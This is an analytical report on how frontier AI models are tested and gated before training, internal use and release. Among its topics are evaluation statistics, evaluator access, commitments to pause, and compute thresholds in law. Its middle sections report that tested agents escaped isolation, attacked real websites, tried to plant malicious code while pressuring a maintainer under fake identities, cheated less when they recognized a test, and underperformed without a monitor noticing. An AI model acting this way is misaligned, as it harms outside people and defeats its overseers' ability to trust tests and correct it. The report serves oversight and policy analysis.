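Agent tests are too slow and expensive for numbers like that. METR runs each of its tasks six times. Six failures on one task are consistent with a true success rate of up to 39 percent. (The 3/n shortcut, which is inaccurate for so few trials, gives 50 percent.) METR gets a more precise overall result by combining more than a hundred tasks, but it doesn't report the length of task that a model can complete 99 percent of the time. That would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

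The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Attempts at the same task often end the same way, as GPT-5's results show, so ten attempts at each of ten tasks may provide much less evidence than 100 separate trials. If they always ended the same way, the developer would have only ten independent results, and ten failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent across tasks of that kind.

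One remedy is to test the stages of a task separately, starting the model on each later stage with the earlier ones already complete. Suppose a task has two stages and the model completes each in three trials out of 100. If the stages are independent, the estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.09 percent, so 100 trials of the whole task would probably produce no successes. Even if both true rates were twice as high, the combined rate would be under 0.4 percent, whereas 100 failures in 100 trials of the whole task would be consistent with a rate as high as 3 percent.

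### Whether the test measures the danger

A precise score is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses automated checks to decide whether a model has solved a software problem. METR asked people who maintain such software to review solutions that had passed, and they would have rejected roughly half of those written by recent AI agents. A model that scores 80 percent on the benchmark may therefore produce acceptable work only about 40 percent of the time without human feedback or better elicitation.

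An error in this direction causes a false alarm in a safety test. Benchmarks can also understate danger, because they usually test the model alone. A person may be able to do the one step the model can't, as in the earlier ten-step example.

A controlled trial of human uplift measures how well people and the model perform together by comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so one group is unlikely to do better because its members were more skilled. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

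Such trials can show whether a benchmark is a good substitute for them. If uplift rises with benchmark scores from one model to the next, a developer has some reason to rely on the benchmark between trials. If only the scores rise, the benchmark may be measuring knowledge while the participants' main obstacle is laboratory skill.

Small trials can miss large effects. Suppose 20 percent of 50 people succeed at a task without a model and 30 percent of another 50 succeed with one. The estimated uplift is ten percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −7 to +27. The effect is not statistically significant, even though the model might have more than doubled the success rate. Halving the width of that interval would take 200 people in each group. If nobody in either group of 50 succeeds, the true success rate in each could still be as high as about 6 percent, by the 3/n rule.

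Participants may also be less motivated than real attackers, or worse at using the model. Researchers can pay for good results and train participants, but they can't do much about how long a trial takes. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after 75 days, so a trial that takes several months may report on a model that is no longer the most capable. Its results would still be valuable for calibrating the cheaper tests that developers run on the newer model.

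### Tests that models outgrow

A test also understates ability when a model gets close to the maximum score. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), researchers could once cite low scores on particular benchmarks as evidence of what AI couldn't do, but by early 2026 this was becoming difficult, even with METR's time horizon tests.

METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours of human work. Horizons had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a 16-hour horizon becomes 128 hours in a year. A 128-hour task would take a person more than three working weeks, and METR would need many people to do such tasks to establish how long each one takes.

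The human times also introduce error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzed the results to allow for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. At the recent pace, a factor of 2.3 is almost five months of progress. A gate has to decide about a single model, whose position on the trend is less certain than the trend itself.

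In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. They added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which they had to estimate how long people would take. Newsroom America reports that the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

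This difference makes a threshold for automated research hard to test. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model at coding and math because a program can check the answers. Neither developers nor testers have such a check for whether a model has chosen a good research direction. A long time horizon on coding tasks therefore doesn't show that a model can take over a research program. The poor results on judgment tasks don't rule it out either, because they come from a few hand-scored tasks and might have improved with a better setup.

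Cyber tests face the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. This is clear evidence of what the two models can do, but the range can't show how much more they can do. AISI will need a harder range to measure any improvement in their successors.

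### Models that recognize tests

Models increasingly recognize when people are testing them. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this. After comparing 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests, METR reported in November that recent models were getting better at telling the two kinds apart.

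Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts from its behavior audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32 to 36 percent. A second AI model produced these estimates from readings of the audited model's internal activity. The figures concern how a model behaves, so they don't show that it hides abilities. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

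A small experiment on the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In November 2026, peralice gave the model a task on which it could cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). It cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a test of behavior. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the figures come from adding one sentence to the instructions in one test environment.

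If those rates applied in general, a model that recognized half its tests would cheat in about 20 percent of them. A developer who took that figure as the model's real rate would underestimate the 34 percent rate in unrecognized situations. Measuring behavior both ways, as peralice did, at least shows how sensitive the score is. But if the model already suspects a test when nobody mentions one, this method can't show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

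A model's ability to recognize a test has less effect on ability results unless the model also underperforms deliberately. METR looked for signs of this when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. It used AI to review the model's reasoning and found deliberate underperformance unlikely, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether anything could make the results misleading, and the answers increased its confidence.

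That method depends on readable reasoning and may not work as well on newer models. OpenAI's monitor, for example, missed most of the wrong answers that GPT-6 Astra gave when told to underperform without being detected. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers could provide another check. If a small amount of training raises its score much more than it does for comparable models, the original score was probably too low, whether or not the model was deliberately underperforming.

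OpenAI has concluded that it needs evidence from outside formal tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that the company also monitors models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehavior. Monitoring real work avoids the need to make a test look real, but it can reveal a problem only after the model has begun the work. AISI has separately warned that monitoring is advancing too slowly compared with the models.

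### Short windows and limited access

Outside testers can do all this only if a developer gives them enough time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, which involves roughly 1,000 runs. In theory, it could finish the runs in about a day, but software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating. If a developer allows ten days, METR may have no time to investigate an odd result or try a better setup. Fine-tuning and a new round of tests would take even longer.

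Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most outside assessments used only public information and products. When developers do share more, they can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from the best of current practice to audits that could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two not yet feasible.

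METR's access determined what it could check in its late-2026 reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Even so, reviewers who have only the company's report can check its reasoning but not the tests behind it.

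METR had much deeper access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Newsroom America summarizes the finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress, the level at which Anthropic's own threshold applies. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on a close question without seeing most of the key evidence.

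Governments can restrict access too. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (September 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released three days before the article. A gate that requires a test by a specific outside body needs a substitute in case that body can't get the model.

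### Tests that reached real systems

In mid-2026, several tests put outsiders at risk. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system where AI agents were taking a hacking test. The test involved 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

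In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on human vigilance.

AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure what a capable attacker might achieve. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible within its intended limits. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, because agents also exceeded the limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI couldn't yet determine when the agents understood that their actions were real.

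The other five models took no unauthorized actions in their 44 runs, but this doesn't show that they were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which misbehaved in one run in 35, or 2.9 percent. Even if the 44 runs were independent, the true rate for the group could be as high as 6.6 percent. And not all of the 122 runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind.

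OpenAI's Hugging Face incident that July also began with a cyber test. According to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), the agents were supposed to be working in isolation but found a way onto the internet. They then identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark. A model that obtains such information can get a score that overstates its skill at the intended task, but the break-in also shows a different and more worrying ability.

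In a separate incident, the security company Irregular invented a target for a hacking exercise, but the target's name matched a real website, and a configuration error had connected the test to the internet. According to OpenAI, its model attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the simulation. Irregular paused the evaluations.

AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around October 1, about two months after the incident (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. During those two months, OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models. A developer that relies on outside testers needs to know beforehand whether it will wait if they have to pause testing.

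Better containment can make tests less realistic. An attacker has the whole internet, but a model in a closed network may fail because it can't download a tool it needs. Testers can put copies of the necessary tools and websites inside the closed network and block everything else. They should also assume that a model trained with ten times more compute will be better at finding ways out. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

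### When a failure shows that an ability is absent

One genuine success is enough to show that a model has an ability, although it may not show how reliably the model can use it. Testers only have to confirm that the model didn't find the answer online, exploit a flaw in the scoring or get help that an attacker wouldn't have.

A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability when the test is easier than the dangerous task and covers a step the task requires. For example, if every route to a certain weapon requires a particular laboratory procedure, and neither the model alone nor a likely user with its help can complete that procedure, the model can't supply the missing ability. The evidence is strong if the testers fine-tuned the model, gave it as much time as an attacker would have, and ran enough trials to account for the number of real attempts they expect.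 They also need some reason to believe that the model performed as well as it could.

Small models often meet these conditions, because they fail at basic steps by a wide margin. Frontier models now pass most of the easier tests, so their remaining failures tend to be on tasks about as hard as the dangerous activity itself. A failure on one of these tasks shows only that one team didn't find the ability with the effort it made. The same model may pass later if someone invents a better technique.

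Misbehavior is even harder to rule out, because a model may act differently when it recognizes a test, and rare misbehavior can still matter over millions of uses. A developer can only estimate an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves in situations like those tested.

A company should therefore not just report that a model "cannot" do something. It could report that a fine-tuned version failed all 100 attempts at a specified task, with 40 hours for each, and that its success rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The people responsible for the gate can then decide whether 3 percent is low enough for the harm in question.

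## What happens when a model passes or fails

A developer has to decide at which stage to hold a model until its test results are in, and what the developer must do if those results are bad or unclear.

### Four places to put the gate

A gate can come before training starts, at checkpoints during training, before the company's own staff use the model, or before release. An earlier gate can prevent more kinds of harm, but the people deciding know less about the model.

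| Gate | Evidence available | Harm it can still prevent | Harm it comes too late for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts; the previous model's results; the state of the company's security | Any harm from the new model | None |
| At checkpoints | Tests of a partly trained model; records of its behavior in training | Harm from abilities it has yet to gain; theft or misuse of the finished model | Anything the model did earlier in the run |
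| Before internal use | Tests of the finished model | Misuse by staff; sabotage of the company's work; use of the model to build its successor | Theft or escape during training |
| Before release | The same tests, plus experience of internal use | Misuse by customers and the public | Theft, sabotage or misuse inside the company |

The case for the earlier gates goes back to at least October 2023. *Responsible capability scaling*, part of the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, warned then that a high-risk model could do harm without being released, if it leaked, if someone stole it or if something went wrong during internal use. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and concludes that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices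 developers use to manage them.

Reinforcement learning is probably a large part of the reason. During this stage, a model may run code and use tools many thousands of times before anyone has tested the finished version. An agent that escapes its isolated environment during training could attack an outside computer, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Testing the model partway through reinforcement learning can therefore prevent harm that a test at the end would come too late to stop.

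In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use, though OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration.

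Under the guidelines described in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. The documents then go to senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. This last rule is a good one for any gate, because a distracted or absent employee then causes a delay instead of letting a dangerous run continue.

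The gate before internal use matters most for automated AI research, because a model can start improving its successor as soon as staff can use it. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a rule that no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An employee could technically satisfy the rule by approving a thousand proposed changes without reading them.

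If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can partly reverse a mistake at the release gate by withdrawing the model or adding restrictions. The release gate has to be much stricter for open-weight models because the company can't withdraw them.

A late gate is also harder to enforce because the company has already spent more money. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the 100-day run to 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, or $700,000 a day. A company that decides not to start the run can spend the money on something else. A 20-day halt midway costs $14 million if the chips stand idle. By the time the company considers release, it has spent the full $70 million and may have customers waiting. This is a strong reason to settle the consequences of a bad result before training begins.

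### If-then commitments

Most companies have tried to settle what happens after an evaluation with if-then commitments: if a model has a dangerous ability, a set of safeguards must be in place before work continues. METR found this structure in each policy it studied, with safeguards to protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) against theft and safeguards on its use. The arrangement appeals to people who disagree about the danger, because someone who doubts that a model will ever help novices make weapons gives up little by promising to act if one does.

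A commitment of this kind also needs a rule for unclear results. Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model can complete some dangerous task more than 1 percent of the time, and the model fails all 100 trials. By the 3/n rule, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent. If the company has to act only when testers demonstrate the ability, it can proceed without safeguards. If it has to act unless testers rule the ability out, it must hold the model back or have testers run about 200 more trials.

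Anthropic applied the stricter rule when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the model had improved enough on relevant tests that Anthropic could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied its next level of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time. These included automated classifiers that screen conversations for help with such weapons, and tighter security to make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic described the step as precautionary and provisional, and kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the basic level.

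The decision shows that a company can act on an uncertain result. It was also a relatively easy test of the commitment, because Anthropic had already prepared the safeguards. It could introduce them on the day of release and did not have to hold the model back to follow the rule.

### The promise to pause

From 2023 onward, Anthropic's policies would have required it to pause development and deployment if a model had reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

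*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives two of the company's reasons. The first is a collective action problem, because the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The second is that the promise created a bad incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it, which might mislead the public about the risk.

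Security shows how hard the safeguards could become to meet. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry reach RAND Security Level 4, which is meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, but it no longer promises to reach that level alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has argued that no one can currently reach the next level up. A company that promised to pause until it reached such a level could be stopped indefinitely.

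The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to argue for regulation to the US government.

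Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It also promises to make a serious effort to match any competitor with better safeguards, if it can do so at a similar cost. Anthropic may sometimes justify continuing by arguing that its model adds little to the risk other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

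Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the most important omission from Anthropic's policy is a gate before deployment. For the higher thresholds, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become much more likely, and Anthropic judges whether its own argument is strong. Mowshowitz objects that a company can always convince itself if the stakes are high enough. He also worries that Anthropic will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause, which would make pausing difficult even if its leaders wanted to.

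Williams and Freund share some of these concerns. They expect Anthropic to be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because reporting high risk will attract less attention than breaking a promise would. Other companies modeled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without becoming as transparent. But Williams and Freund came to view the change more favorably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They think that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have either fallen behind or used the exception, and using the exception would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. They prefer that Anthropic dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks.

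The Opus 4 decision suggests that the incentive problem is real but narrower than Anthropic's argument implies. Anthropic did act on an unclear result when it was able to put the safeguards in place. A developer's temptation to deny that a model has crossed a threshold probably grows with the burden that admitting it would impose. Dropping the burdensome requirements removes the temptation, but so would giving the judgment to someone who doesn't bear that burden.

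Later events also weaken the claim that a company can't stop alone. OpenAI halted development of its models in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it did so again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again. These halts show that a leading developer can accept some delay without an agreement among its rivals, but not that it would accept a long one. Both halts also followed incidents, and the second was to end when OpenAI was confident in its safeguards, which nobody outside the company could measure.

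### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, without attributing this to any existing model. The announcement appeared in the documents for its stock market launch. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the wording changed:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterward.
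- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- On November 9, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.
- On November 10, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

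The last two statements are compatible because the threshold can be met in two ways. One is for a model to replace the company's researchers, which Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, and a forecast of this is enough because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

There is good reason to allow forecasts here, because benchmark results show a faster pace only after the company has done the research that produced it, and by then the faster research may already be producing the next model. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both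 organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Acceleration is so hard to measure that a difference of 1.5 percent is far too small to settle the question. A company that waited for a clear reading of 2.0 could easily be months late.

Outsiders can't check the forecast. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Anthropic also redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models that it thought might help competitors. Such forecasts have been unreliable, so a company's bare statement that it expects to cross a threshold is hard to evaluate. A gate that relies on forecasts should at least require the company to show an outside reviewer its written forecast, including the result that would change its mind, even if it can't publish the forecast.

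The consequences were also mild. At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and an "eyes on everything" system that records critical development work and uses AI to look for threats from people and AI systems. It doesn't call for a pause, and the company was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. This fits Anthropic's argument that a company will be more candid about reaching a threshold if the consequences are milder. The drawback is that the finding did not by itself stop or slow anything.

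### Amodei's delays and waiting periods

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On November 30, twenty days after the threshold finding, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and announced several steps that Anthropic would take on its own.

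Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei did not attribute the delay to any particular incident and might extend it (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models while it waits for better misuse classifiers (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are now moving.

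Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. During that time, staff can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project predict that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The forecasters expect a longer delay from the waiting periods, if developers observe them the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

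| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying pretraining slows progress so little because research continues in the meantime. When the run starts in January, the company can use whatever better methods it has found since November. The waiting period instead slows progress by making researchers use the older model for longer. Suppose each new model makes research 20 percent faster. A company that waits 14 days before using one loses that speedup for the whole wait, but can make up the lost work in a little over two days at the faster pace. The loss grows if each model is a larger improvement, or if the wait is long enough for several improvements to accumulate.

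These estimates are uncertain, and the estimate for the legal wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models. To prevent this, a law would need to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, just as a compute interval is measured from the last model tested.

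In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of models might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a far more dangerous system. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, six of them would add only 84 days. Lifland would go much further than Amodei and have developers pause AI research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

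Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If it needs a year or two of careful work, several short delays could provide a meaningful part of that time, but if it needs decades, they would make almost no difference.

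The wait at a gate is better judged against the time that testing takes. A 14-day wait is too short for a full round of testing, which Anthropic thought should take about a month, unless much of the testing happens before training ends. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a full round, a second attempt at elicitation and some fixes, but not for the longest trials with human participants.

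A waiting period that ends on schedule whatever the tests find also only adds a delay. Anthropic has not tied the end of its 14-day period to any test result. Amodei's proposed legislation would add that link through a separate principle that stops models that reach certain capability thresholds from going ahead without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland doubts that anyone can yet judge such improvements well enough and would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research.

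### Who should decide

The company knows its model best and can act fastest, but it loses money and perhaps its lead if the training run is blocked. Internal vetoes like OpenAI's help by making it harder for one executive to push a run through, but the reviewers all work for the same company and may own shares in it.

Outside evaluators don't have the same stake in the result as the company. The AI Security Institute adds that state-backed evaluators can draw on national security information that a company lacks. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Parekh compares this arrangement to bank supervision. It would solve much of the access problem that limited METR's reviews, because evaluators could watch how staff ran a test as well as read the final report. But unless they can also stop a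 model, their main power is to tell others what they found, and that depends on what the company lets them publish.

Even a government evaluator may have little authority. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the country's AI Security Institute can't legally compel a company to provide a model and depends on developers' goodwill. The institute is not seeking to mandate requirements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists model access, independent verification, controls on training and internal deployment, and a power to stop among the gaps in Britain's approach.

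Amodei would give governments the power to block both releases and internal training or use, under a defined process that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this, though he expects contested judgments because the science of risk assessment is immature. He thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Mowshowitz, discussing Anthropic's policy in early 2026, acknowledged the danger that a government could use an arbitrary veto over releases as leverage for other purposes. The US government has already forced Anthropic to withdraw models once, in June 2026. It may also decline to use such a power when it is needed. Asked about AI risks in September, President Trump replied that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

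The company, an outside evaluator and the government should each have a role in the decision, and none should decide alone. The company should have to run the tests and state its conclusions, and it should always be free to stop. An outside evaluator with full access should then judge whether the evidence supports those conclusions. The government should set the thresholds in advance and be able to block a model that exceeds them. If the evaluator disagrees with the company or has not finished in time, the company should hold the model back.

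## Compute thresholds in law

The EU set its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher. The table summarizes these laws, the revoked US federal order from 2023 and the US federal testing framework of 2026.

| Measure | Line | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
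| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | Similar to California's, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
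| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the government on training, security and red-teaming results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US testing framework | none published | Voluntary tests of hacking ability | Completed by August 2026 |

### The EU's threshold

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51* shows the same threshold in the consolidated text of July 27.

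The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply the compute threshold. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They also give a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must then supply documentation and have a copyright policy. The duty to test for systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP.

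A provider must estimate the total training compute before it starts the main pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can be months before a finished model exists to test. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total, because later reinforcement learning could raise it above the threshold.

The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider whose estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP can't be sure whether its model exceeds the threshold.

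A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced. It may support this with benchmark scores forecast from smaller models, so the forecasting methods described earlier have a legal use. It can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk. It must still meet all the obligations while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

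These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Commission says it can now demand access to a model for testing, fine the provider up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its AI Office, which supervises providers, prefers to start with technical discussions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026.

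*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public.

### What the EU counts

The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines give these examples:

| Counts | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
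| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Training a "parent" model that this one learns from (distillation) |
| | Training separate reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

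If a provider generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. The same reasoning suggests it should also count discarded attempts in reinforcement learning, though the guidelines don't mention them explicitly.

The exemption for distillation can matter more. Suppose a company has a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. It uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate training text with this model and another 6 × 10^24 to train a small model on that text. The small model's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10^25, even though it learned from a model trained with ten times that threshold.

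*Beyond Training* notes that none of the EU or US compute thresholds covers the computation used to run a model after training. A company can therefore give a released model much more time to reason without increasing the compute counted toward a threshold.

### Modified models

If a provider keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the total. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the change is significant. The guidelines generally consider a change significant if it used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

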